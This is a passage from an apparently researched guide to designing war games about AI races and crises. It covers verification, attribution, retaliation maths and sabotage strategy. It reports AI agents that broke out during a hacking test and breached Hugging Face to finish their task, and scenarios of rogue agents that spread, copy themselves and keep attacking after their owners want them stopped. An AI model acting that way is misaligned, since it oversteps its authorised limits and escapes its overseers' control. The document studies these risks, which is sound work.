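Groupthink can still badly distort the players' beliefs during discussion. Suppose an intelligence chief reports one sign and two colleagues say they find it convincing. If the other players treat each colleague's agreement as another independent sign, their belief will rise from 31 to 64 and then to 88 per cent, although they have heard only one piece of evidence. The organisers can detect this by collecting written beliefs again after the discussion and checking whether they have risen without anyone mentioning new evidence.

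The missile gap suggests two further roles for players. One could be an official whose budget will grow if the threat is real, and who honestly believes it is. Another could hold evidence that can't be used in public. Photographs from secret U-2 spy plane flights didn't support the alarming figures, but Eisenhower wouldn't release them for fear of exposing the flights. A Blue president in the same position might know that Red is not close and still face a Congress that demands action.

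### Judging two claims in Two Moonshots

Players in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario cannot quickly check the claim that China can reach AGI within 12 months by spending US$200 billion, or the claim that an American company has reached it already. Girven lists "credible technical verification" among the needs that came up across the six runs.

The company's claim is about an existing system, which outsiders could in principle test, whereas the Chinese timetable is about a system that nobody has built. Even if the intelligence agencies are right that Beijing has approved the money and the date, Beijing could be wrong about what the money will achieve. Predd and colleagues report that players saw they would have to judge the technical truth of both claims before they could advise the President.

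As part of the debate about how to respond to China, players also argued about what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

Much of the division among players came from disagreement over whether a first-mover advantage would last. Players debated how American security would suffer if China crossed the threshold first, and they wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the advantage would be lasting. Those who thought it would were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. They also wanted to move faster than normal government procedures allow. How much time players thought they had depended on what each of them meant by AGI.

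A designer who reuses the scenario should record how likely each player thinks the claim is to be true separately from how large an advantage they think it would bring. Suppose one player gives China a 20 per cent chance of reaching AGI by its target date but expects AGI to be decisive. Another puts the chance at 80 per cent but expects the United States to catch up within months. Both may recommend waiting. If new intelligence then convinces them that China will succeed, the first may demand immediate action while the second sees no reason to change course. Someone reading notes that record only "both players favoured waiting" would be likely to mistake the first player's change of mind for panic.

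The scenario would also work well if players did not know the true state of progress. The control team could prepare four versions, one for each combination of China being on schedule or years behind and the company's claim being sound or exaggerated, and give every group the same opening reports. Players could then spend a week of game time having government experts test the company's system. Comparing the groups would show whether the test improved their advice or whether they had committed themselves before the result arrived.

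### When only the developer knows

Governments may know little about AI systems in their own countries. In the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model, so they relied on risk assessments that its developer provided voluntarily and had reasons to slant. The officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one.

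In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards as an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download. The government's main means of control had been to pressure FlowGPT's developer, which had no effect on a model that people had already downloaded. Afterwards, the officials' priorities included independent experts who could evaluate AI systems and a regular flow of information from developers. Shamir and colleagues note that governments could use public funding and procurement to obtain more of that information.

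A developer's assurance that its model is safe may tell ministers very little. Suppose ministers think there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. The developer wants to stay in business, so it would call the model safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. Its assurance should lower the ministers' estimate of the chance of danger only from 50 to 46 per cent. A pass from an independent laboratory that passes 95 per cent of safe models but only 20 per cent of dangerous ones would lower it to 17 per cent. A developer that calls a dangerous model safe need not be lying, since it may have tested the model less thoroughly than a sceptical outsider would.

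These three sessions were about crime and a domestic company, so they are not direct evidence about a race between states, but they point to a problem that designers of such games can easily miss. If Washington doesn't know how advanced its own leading company is, it can't truthfully tell Beijing, and Beijing has little reason to believe what it says. The control team can represent this by giving the true test results to the company's player and giving the officials only that player's summary.

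### Whether ignorance makes players more aggressive

Experts disagree about whether the uncertainty is the main danger. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competitors in a hurry neglect safety and security. The editors point out that competitive pressure might also make openness less likely, which is a serious difficulty for Kreps's argument.

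CSIS tested part of this in early 2023 with two games, reported in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival called Purple. CSIS invented the countries so that players would rely less on their views of the United States and China. It randomly assigned players to two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both received the same briefing, except that one group's intelligence estimate described how far Purple had built AI into its military and government, while the other group's left this unknown. Only the players' knowledge varied, because CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever Green did.

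In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, which covered diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. Players who knew about Purple's AI and players who didn't showed no statistically significant difference in the kinds of response they chose or in average severity. But those who knew chose the mildest level of response ten times, against four times in the other group, because they expected Purple's systems to detect a weak signal. Those who didn't know used more middling responses to probe what Purple could do. These made up 60 per cent of their choices, against 36 per cent among the players who knew.

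In the second round, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, it struck widely across both countries, hitting Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases. Players chose military responses, said which part of Purple's forces they wanted to hit, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation on a scale from 1 to 6. Players who knew about Purple's AI and players who didn't showed no significant difference in their targets or ratings. But in the third round, those who didn't know chose a significantly more aggressive conventional response. They argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning that a hard blow would make up for their lack of information and persuade Purple to stop. Those who knew preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

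This result gives only weak support to Kreps's worry. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If six independent tests each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about one in four. The players also talked to one another, so one persuasive person could have swayed several choices. In addition, the group with full information faced a rival whose AI was roughly equal to its own. Players in the other group may have hit harder because they feared that Purple was ahead, and uncertainty alone might not have had that effect. A third group that knew Purple was ahead would help separate the two explanations. CSIS recommends more treatments and more players.

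The results that showed no difference should also be interpreted cautiously. CSIS concludes that AI "does not pose risks on its own", but every player faced a rival that had AI, so there was no comparison group whose rival lacked it. With so few players, even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected. The games also dealt with AI that helps commanders process information and choose options, where the stakes are much lower than when a rival is on the verge of AGI.

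The discussions are still useful to designers. Both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, although they realised that Purple might mistake it for preparation for war. Players who didn't know about Purple's AI also used diplomacy more to find out about it. In a game about an AI lead, gathering information should therefore be risky. If Blue breaks into a Red laboratory's network to see how advanced the model is, Red may reasonably conclude that Blue is preparing to sabotage it.

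### Verification as a move

A verification move lets one side check the other's programme with its consent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors can count chips on site and re-run computing work to confirm that it was what the owner said. It assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes measuring a data centre's power draw to tell whether it is developing a model or serving users, and inspecting buildings during construction to make sure they contain no hidden rooms.

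*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking that states are obeying a ban on certain AI research. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and auditors who work full-time inside leading laboratories, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Designers can copy some of these from existing precedents. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets a state demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host can't refuse. But no state has ever used that right, so a designer shouldn't assume that players will demand an inspection just because the rules allow it.

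These checks work better against large projects than small ones. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two well-known models with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers that amount effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, and testing them at large scale takes far more chips. A reasonable rule is to let Red run small experiments with no risk of discovery, and to give Blue some chance of noticing each large training run. Spreading a run across many small sites should lower that chance. Hiring will also become a weaker sign as AI takes over more of the research, since copies of a model are easier to hide than people.

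A check changes a decision only if it moves the player's belief across the threshold for acting. Suppose Blue's president will approve a drastic measure if the chance that Red is within a year of AGI is at least 50 per cent, and two independent signs have raised that chance to 64 per cent. Blue then runs a check that never gives false alarms, and it finds nothing. The table shows what share of real programmes the check must be able to detect for this result to bring the chance below 50 per cent.

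| Blue's belief before the check | Needed to bring it down to 50% | Needed to bring it down to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | Already below 50% | 75% |
| 64% | 44% | 94% |
| 88% | 86% | 98% |

A check that catches just under half of secret programmes could therefore stop a president who is at 64 per cent. To bring the president back to the original 10 per cent, it would have to catch nearly all of them. This is worth telling players who dismiss an imperfect check and those who treat a clean result as proof.

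The chance that a check catches something depends on where inspectors look as well as how well they look. During the missile gap, General Curtis LeMay argued that the Soviet missiles were in places the U-2 had not photographed. Such places existed, but every set of photographs without missiles should still have lowered his estimate somewhat. The next table applies the same reasoning to five moves, again starting with Blue at 64 per cent and ready to act at 50. The shares in the second column are example settings, since no state has yet verified an agreement of this kind and there is no record of success rates to use. The third column is calculated from them.

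| Move | Share of secret programmes within its reach | How many of those it must detect | How Red could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips at declared data centres | 30% | Not enough even if it detects all | Keep the chips elsewhere |
| Monitor power use at large data centres | 70% | 63% | Spread the training over smaller sites |
| Inspect three of five equally suspect sites at short notice | 60% | 73% | Move the evidence before inspectors arrive |
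| Place auditors in the leading laboratories | 50% | 88% | Give the project to another organisation |
| Interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | 90% | 49% | Keep the team small and threaten those who talk |

With these settings, a perfect count of declared chips would lower Blue's belief only to 55 per cent, because most secret programmes would be somewhere else. The count may still be worth doing alongside other checks. But if Red could defeat two checks by moving the project to one hidden site, the control team should not multiply their effects, just as players should not count one engineer's story twice.

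When a check finds something, its weight as evidence depends on how often it gives false alarms. If Blue puts the chance of a secret programme at 31 per cent, a positive result will raise that estimate above 50 per cent only if the result is more than 2.25 times as likely when a programme exists as when it doesn't. If a whistleblower comes forward in half of the cases where there is a programme, false reports must occur in fewer than 22 per cent of the cases where there isn't one. For a report to raise Blue's estimate to 90 per cent, the rate of false reports must be below about 2.5 per cent. That is hard to achieve if the channel offers money and asylum to anyone with a convincing story.

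Red may also refuse inspection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps, argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Red therefore has good reasons to refuse even if it has no secret programme. If Red would refuse 90 per cent of the time with a secret programme and 45 per cent of the time without one, a refusal should raise Blue's estimate of the probability that the programme exists from 31 to 47 per cent. Players who treat refusal as proof of a secret programme will raise their estimate much further.

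Verification takes time, and the results go out of date. The control team might provide the results of a short-notice inspection within days, while auditors need months to learn how a laboratory works. At a doubling time of four months, a system inspected three months ago could since have improved by a factor of about 1.7. Each result should therefore include the date of the inspection, and players should have to decide whether to pay for another one.

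## Writing uncertain attribution into the scenario

An inspection can usually wait a few weeks, but after an attack that has killed people, players may have to respond before anyone knows who was responsible. This problem predates advanced AI. Molander and colleagues encountered it in their 1995 exercise, and the *Cyber ShockWave Report*, about a later American simulation, calls attribution a particular difficulty in deciding how to respond to a cyberattack. AI makes attribution harder because the attack may come from a system that nobody told to attack.

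### Four questions about one attack

Players will ask "who did it?", but the control team should settle four separate matters before play:

1. Which system carried out the attack?
2. Who was running that system?
3. Did anyone order the attack?
4. Was the damage an accident?

A July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, shows why these need separate answers. According to CSIS, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got onto the internet, combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws, and broke into the site to complete their test. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had joined the attack. OpenAI owned the agents and was running them, but nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. It is less clear whether to call the break-in an accident, since the agents carried it out methodically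 but no person had meant them to.

The answers can also point to different countries. Suppose a Chinese ministry steals an American model and tells it to spy on an electricity company in Texas, and the model shuts down the grid by mistake. Investigators who identify the model may suspect an American. If they trace the operator, they may conclude that China has attacked the grid, although the ministry ordered only spying.

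Players may even have to work out whether an attack happened. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026), a video about a war game on disruptions to American infrastructure, warns that officials may not know whether the disruptions share a cause or are a coincidence. A designer can include an ordinary breakdown, such as a failed software update at a port, in the same week as a real cyberattack. Players who blame the rival for both will overestimate its reach.

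### The suspect that nuclear games lacked

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human guidance, for example by writing and running its own software. In a nuclear crisis game, an attack might come from a government, an officer who exceeds orders, terrorists or faulty equipment. In a game about AI, it might also come from a *rogue agent*, an AI agent that no person controls. Unlike a missile launched by mistake, a rogue agent might copy itself into computers in twenty countries and pick new targets after its owner wants it to stop.

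The effect of retaliation depends on whether anyone controls the agent. A threat may persuade a government to call off its next attack. But if no one controls the agent, the government whose laboratory built it cannot call off the attack, and may be suffering from it too. Bombing the country's data centres could kill the engineers who know most about how to stop the agent.

Rogue agents also give guilty governments an excuse. A Red team that ordered an attack can say that one of its agents malfunctioned, just as an innocent team would. The designer should let Red make this claim and support it by giving Blue the agent's logs, which would also show how Red's system works. An innocent Red then has to decide whether clearing its name is worth revealing this.

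### Robot Insurgency

RAND designed Robot Insurgency partly to explore the loss of control over a powerful AI. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players. In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, but nobody can tell the players who is behind the attacks.

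In all four runs, players tried to identify the attacker, asked whether China was involved, and wanted to know what might be hit next. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

The second turn is set one week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking control of factories. The agents do not communicate, and their goals are unknown. Every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In the two runs that discussed public messaging, some players thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians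 would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Partner whose help is needed at once |

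As the players recognised, the United States could hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation against a rogue agent. Mistakenly starting with a military response could also rule out cooperation later. If American ships were already moving, Chinese leaders would have good reason to think that a request to disconnect their data centres was a trick. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country could manage on its own a crisis triggered by autonomous agents, so losing the other's help would be serious.

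Some measures made sense whoever was guilty. The players called these "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets, such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised;
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

These measures are not quite "no-regret", because they can still do harm. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it, and a rival that sees the United States sealing off its military networks may think an attack is coming. A designer should therefore give each measure a drawback. Otherwise every sensible group will choose all of them, and the organisers will learn little about how players set priorities.

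The runs clearly show that attribution mattered to the players, but they don't show the consequences of getting it wrong. Smith and colleagues don't report how many groups leaned towards confronting China in the first turn, and the scripted second turn never made any such group ask an angry Chinese government for help. Anyone who reuses the scenario should also rename it, since "Robot Insurgency" reveals the culprit.

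### Hesitation in the CSIS games

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) reports on three games about a deadly cyberattack on the United States. Senior experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played cabinet-level officials. Each game had a different suspect, which was also attacking or threatening a neighbour or rival abroad. At the end, the organisers asked the players whether the United States was at war.

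| Suspect | Target | Deaths | Confidence in attribution | Players who said "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid in winter | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Water plant in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence. Another blamed activist hackers possibly based in Romania, and the US National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some players were willing to "jump the gun" and accuse Moscow because they thought delay would invite another attack. Others wanted to wait, and asked how they could persuade allies to support the use of force without better evidence. One player complained that "we are not sure who to impose costs against".

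The evidence against China was also weak, but players questioned it less because China was already blockading Taiwan and disrupting American military communications. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago only 11. Players could reasonably consider the blockade, since it gave China a motive. But anyone who wanted to frame China would attack when China had a motive, so a designer should sometimes make a third party responsible for an attack that fits the rival's plans perfectly.

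Players who had high confidence that Iran was guilty quickly called for military strikes. Their confidence may not have been the reason, because the Iran game also had by far the most deaths and the weakest opponent. Harding and colleagues recognise this problem and propose 30 to 40 further games to separate the causes. A simple start would be to keep Iran, the dam and the number of deaths the same, and tell half the groups that intelligence agencies have only low confidence in the attribution.

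Uncertainty seems to have made the CSIS players hesitate, while Robot Insurgency's players said it would make them more aggressive. These findings are compatible because the players were uncertain about different things. Players have reason to wait when they don't know whom to punish, and to act when they don't know where the next attack will fall. A designer who just makes the intelligence "unclear" may increase both kinds of uncertainty, so that their effects cancel out. It is better to vary them separately, for example by telling some groups that the attacker has lost its access to American networks.

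The CSIS players didn't raise the attacker's intent themselves, and when the organisers asked about it, most said it didn't matter. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players wanted to be able to find out whether an AI agent's attack was an accident. The CSIS suspects were all states engaged in some other hostile act, and nothing in the scenarios suggested that a machine had acted alone. Players are unlikely to consider an accident unless the scenario gives them a reason to.

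Experts in the Russia game warned that a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks to prepare. Players may therefore lose less by waiting for attribution than they think, because they can prepare a response while the investigation continues. The control team should give each option a preparation time, so players can see which ones they would lose by waiting.

### When protest and foreign action mix

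Some scenarios have no single culprit. Arnold and colleagues describe seven two-hour games of Societal Warfare, the RAND scenario in which a Chinese influence campaign leads to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran the games between June 2025 and April 2026 with former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers as players.

The players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond quickly enough to be useful. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack had become hard to tell apart. Players also concluded that the Chinese messages were not especially convincing and worked because many Americans already distrusted the government and AI companies. Proving that Beijing had spread them might therefore do little to calm people.

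An American might lose her job, watch a Chinese-made video about a data centre and set fire to the building. The police would easily identify her, but officials could still disagree about whether China had attacked the United States. In such a case, the control team should record what each party contributed and what would have happened without that contribution. If she would have started the fire without the video, retaliating against China won't prevent similar fires.

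State and local officials may face such events first, and the players found that communication between these officials and federal agencies was poor. A designer can include this problem by giving the police reports to the player acting as governor and the foreign intelligence to those playing Washington. Neither side can understand the attack until they share what they know, and each may have a reason to withhold it.

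### How sure is sure enough?

The organisers can help players think about retaliation by separating how likely the suspect is to be guilty from how much a mistake would cost. Suppose retaliation gains G if the suspect is guilty and costs L if it is innocent. Both are measured against holding back, so G includes the benefit of not looking weak. If the probability of guilt is p, the average result is

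pG − (1 − p)L.

This is positive only when

p > L ÷ (L + G).

If the loss from retaliating against an innocent country (L) is three times the gain from retaliating against a guilty one (G), retaliation is worthwhile only when the probability of guilt is above 75 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent if L equals G and 90 per cent if L is nine times G. A public accusation that the government can withdraw should therefore need less evidence than a missile strike. The most likely suspect may also be well below the threshold, as when one country has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, two others have 25 per cent each, and the threshold is 75 per cent.

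Players can easily overestimate p if they treat attribution as one question. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure that the system was Chinese. If it was, they are 90 per cent sure that the Chinese government was running it, and if so, 90 per cent sure that someone in that government ordered the attack. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, which is just below the 75 per cent threshold.

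A player who thinks a government deserves punishment for losing control of its own system needs only the first two to be true, and there is an 81 per cent chance that both are. That player would retaliate, while one who cares whether the government gave the order would wait. They read the evidence the same way but disagree about what counts as guilt. The organisers should ask players in writing what they count as guilt before anyone argues for a response.

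The calculation changes again if waiting would reveal the truth. Suppose that L is still three times G, and that retaliation in a week's time would keep half its value. With an 80 per cent chance of guilt, retaliating now is worth 0.2G on average:

0.8G − 0.2 × 3G = 0.2G.

Waiting and retaliating only if the suspect proves guilty is worth 0.8 × 0.5G, or 0.4G. This makes waiting the better choice even though the chance of guilt is above 75 per cent. Acting now is better only if that chance is above about 86 per cent. If retaliation would be worthless after a week, the threshold returns to 75 per cent.

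Nobody can measure G and L precisely in a real crisis, and the formula shouldn't decide the game, but it can help players find out why they disagree. Each player can write down how likely they think the suspect is to be guilty and how sure they would need to be before approving a particular response. If two players both say 70 per cent but one needs 60 and the other 95, more intelligence may not settle their disagreement.

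### How long attribution should take

Two cases from 2026 give a rough range for the delay. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company found about a week later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Australia's government learned of the June intrusion into Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after 84 days. The two delays are not directly comparable, because the first ended when a company identified the likely attacker and the second when a government found out about the intrusion.

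A week is probably optimistic for a crisis between states. OpenAI could examine its own agents and had reasons to cooperate, but a foreign ministry that found the same evidence might delete it. The delay also needs to fit the length of a turn. If turns last a day, players will make about seven decisions before they get a one-week answer, and the game will end long before an 84-day one. If turns last a month, players will have the one-week answer before their next move.

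A short attack may achieve its purpose before anyone can attribute it. In CSIS's Red Kraken exercise, the AI agent playing Beijing disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days. CSIS argues that such an attack works by causing delay and uncertainty, because leaders who are trying to move troops must also work out whether Beijing is signalling, preparing for war or starting one. If the investigation took a week, the ports would be working again before Washington knew who was responsible.

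The control team can release the answers at different times. The delays below are examples, and a designer should change them to suit the scenario.

| Question | Evidence that might answer it | Example delay | How it could mislead players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Traces that match a known model | Two days to a week | Someone else may have downloaded or stolen the model |
| Who ran it? | Accounts, payments and rented computing power | One week to three months | The operator may have used another person's account |
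| Did anyone order it? | Intercepted messages or a human source | A month or more, or never | The source may be repeating a rumour |
| Was it an accident? | The agent's instructions and logs | Only if the operator hands them over | The operator may have altered them |

Even players who know who carried out an attack may be unable to prove it in public. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that public attribution remains a political as well as a technical challenge after an attacker has been identified. In a game, an allied player could see only the evidence that Blue agrees to share, so Blue would have to choose between protecting a spy and winning support for its response.

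### When to reveal the truth

Players in Robot Insurgency learned the cause halfway through, but players in Cyber Surprise never did. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* lists three explanations that remained open: the Chinese state, an AI beyond its operators' control, and a third party exploiting the confusion. Many players favoured aggressive measures without knowing which was true.

Revealing the truth during play helps researchers study how well a group can reverse course. The group's earlier decision must still have consequences, so if players have already attacked China, the Chinese government in the game should still respond to that attack. To study how leaders act under lasting doubt, the control team should withhold the answer until play is over, because players who expect it in the next turn may simply wait for it.

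A game called Tantalus offers a good way to measure what new evidence does. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, used it to study threats in 394 games with 1,090 players. Players chose an action, then heard any threats from others, and could change their minds before the action took effect. The researchers could therefore see what players would have done without the threat. The same procedure would work for attribution:

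1. Each player writes down an answer to the four questions, with probabilities.
2. The group orders a response, which does not take effect yet.
3. The control team delivers new evidence about the attacker. In some runs it has nothing new to report.
4. The group confirms, changes or cancels its order.

The runs without new evidence matter because a second discussion may change people's minds by itself. If half the groups cancel an attack after learning that a rogue agent was responsible, and a third of the groups given no new evidence also cancel, the evidence accounts for only the difference, or about one group in six.

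The culprit should also vary between runs. The organisers can give every group the same opening attack and make China responsible in some runs, a third party in others and a rogue agent in the rest. If the culprit is always a rogue agent, players who have heard about earlier runs will guess it, and officials may come away believing that a real attack is probably nobody's fault. The control team needs to choose the culprit before each run begins. If it waits to see what players decide, it may be tempted to choose whichever culprit makes their decisions look worst.

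In most games, the organisers should reveal who the attacker was in the discussion afterwards. Players should first write down what they believed and why, because people who know the answer tend to remember the evidence as clearer than it was. The main reason to wait longer is that the players' colleagues will take part in later runs. In that case, the organisers can send everyone the answer after the last run, along with the other versions of the scenario, to show how the same evidence could have come from a different attacker.

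## Giving players ways to stop, slow or reassure a rival

Players who think China is months from AGI, or has attacked a power grid, can respond only with the moves the game allows. If they can order sabotage but can't ask for an inspection, a cautious group has to choose between attacking and doing nothing. Some will attack, and the organisers may then report that fear of a decisive lead makes officials aggressive.

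### A menu of moves

A game about an AI lead should offer at least the following moves to every side.

| Move | What it can achieve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up at home | Narrows a gap or extends a lead | Developers cut safety work, and the rival speeds up too |
| Export controls on chips | Slow the rival over months or years | The rival stockpiles, smuggles or builds its own industry |
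| Espionage | Shows how advanced the rival is, and may yield its model weights | The rival finds the spies and expects an attack |
| Covert sabotage | Spoils a training run or damages equipment | The rival restores a saved copy and works out who did it |
| Open cyberattack | Shuts down a data centre and sends a warning | The damage spreads to hospitals or banks |
| Military strike | Destroys buildings, chips or power supplies | People die, and the rival strikes back |
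| Hardening and dispersal | Protects a state's own programme | The rival sees preparation for a bid for dominance |
| Hotline call | Warns the rival, explains an accident or asks for an explanation | The rival lies, or nobody answers |
| Inspection | Gives each side evidence about the other's programme | It takes time and exposes secrets |
| Joint pause | Gives both sides time | One side cheats, or a third state catches up |
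| Pledge not to attack | Eases the rival's fear of a first strike | The rival doesn't believe it |
| Offer to share benefits | Makes coming second less frightening | The rival takes the benefits and keeps racing |

The designer also has to decide what each move uses up and how long it takes to work. If a hotline call uses up a turn and sabotage takes effect at once, players in a hurry will choose sabotage.

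The mix of hostile and peaceful moves on the menu affects how to read the results. If a menu lists ten hostile moves and two peaceful ones, players who pick at random will choose a hostile move 83 per cent of the time, so finding that 80 per cent of moves were hostile would not be evidence that players preferred them. With ten of each, random choice would give 50 per cent, and the same finding would suggest a preference for hostile moves.

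Two mathematical models from RAND show how the moves on offer affect what players do. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets two countries choose only how fast to develop AGI, and in the competitive version both accelerate. In the second model, Root lets two countries sabotage each other, and both do. An organiser can look for the same effect in a game by removing the joint pause option for half the groups. It also helps to ask all players afterwards which move they wanted but couldn't find.

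RAND's game Breakwater is about the choice between these moves. According to RAND, which published an overview on 29 April 2026, the game explores three questions:

- when competitors in the AI race might use preventive action, including cyberattacks or military force, to slow a rival;
- how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect their strategy and the risks they accept;
- what makes the competition more or less stable as it goes on.

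RAND describes its lessons so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so they are better used to decide what to test next than as evidence of how often states would attack.

The overview also distinguishes attacking a rival's AI programme to secure a lead from attacking it to keep the rival from reaching AGI first. Organisers should record which reason players give, because players who fear the rival's AGI might accept a pause that binds both sides, while those who want to stay ahead may reject any agreement that lets the rival catch up.

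### When preventive action pays

Suppose that Blue is deciding whether to sabotage a Red project. Let q be the chance that Red will otherwise gain a decisive lead, s the chance that sabotage would prevent it, D the loss to Blue from such a lead, and C the cost of the escalation that sabotage would cause. Acting pays if

q × s × D > C.

If s is 0.5, D is 100 and C is 20, the left side equals 50q, so Blue should act only if q is above 40 per cent. In the earlier example of a rival approaching AGI, one warning sign would justify a q of 31 per cent. The expected benefit is then 15.5, and Blue should wait. A second, independent sign would raise q to 64 per cent and the expected benefit to 32, so Blue should act.

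However, a project that is close to AGI may not be about to gain a decisive lead. If only half of the projects that come close would gain one, the chance of a decisive lead is 32 per cent rather than 64, and a Blue player who overlooks this would attack when the evidence supports waiting.

The result also depends heavily on how bad players think losing would be. If the scenario leads them to set D at 10,000, the threshold falls from 40 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and almost any rumour seems to justify sabotage. Calling the race "existential" in a briefing may have this effect without anyone noticing. Players should then also reconsider C, since a rival that feels equally threatened may respond with nuclear weapons.

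The risk of retaliation makes acting less attractive. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Red will strike back and inflict a further loss of 40 on Blue, C rises from 20 to 40. The threshold is then 80 per cent, so Blue should wait even at 64 per cent.

Fear of being attacked first has the opposite effect. With q at the original 31 per cent, imagine that Blue also sees a 25 per cent chance that Red will soon attack Blue's own programme, causing a loss of 20. If striking first would prevent that attack, it saves Blue another 5 on average. The benefit of acting rises from 15.5 to 20.5, just above the cost, although Blue has learned nothing new about Red's AI. Red's leaders can make the same calculation about Blue. A game in which only one side can attack leaves out this danger.

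### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the peace through *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), the threat that rivals will sabotage any state's bid to dominate through AI before it succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off that rested on assured retaliation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper was published.

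The argument has six steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could develop weapons that let it dominate everyone else, and might even defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Those rivals couldn't trust a promise to use it peacefully. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system.
3. The likeliest route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. It could turn a small lead into a very large one.
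4. AI projects are easy to disrupt, because they need huge data centres, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
5. Rivals will therefore threaten sabotage. They can start with covert interference and move up to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and, in the end, attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.
6. A state that expects this will not make the bid, and may accept inspections to show that it isn't making one.

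The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* adds that a stable arrangement needs clear escalation protocols, openness about AI infrastructure, and data centres built away from cities.

Critics dispute nearly every step, starting with how suddenly a lead could appear. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would let one state dominate. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could turn those months into an overwhelming lead.

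James Fearon, a political scientist who studies the causes of war, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite his argument but warn, as Karl Mueller does, that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack.

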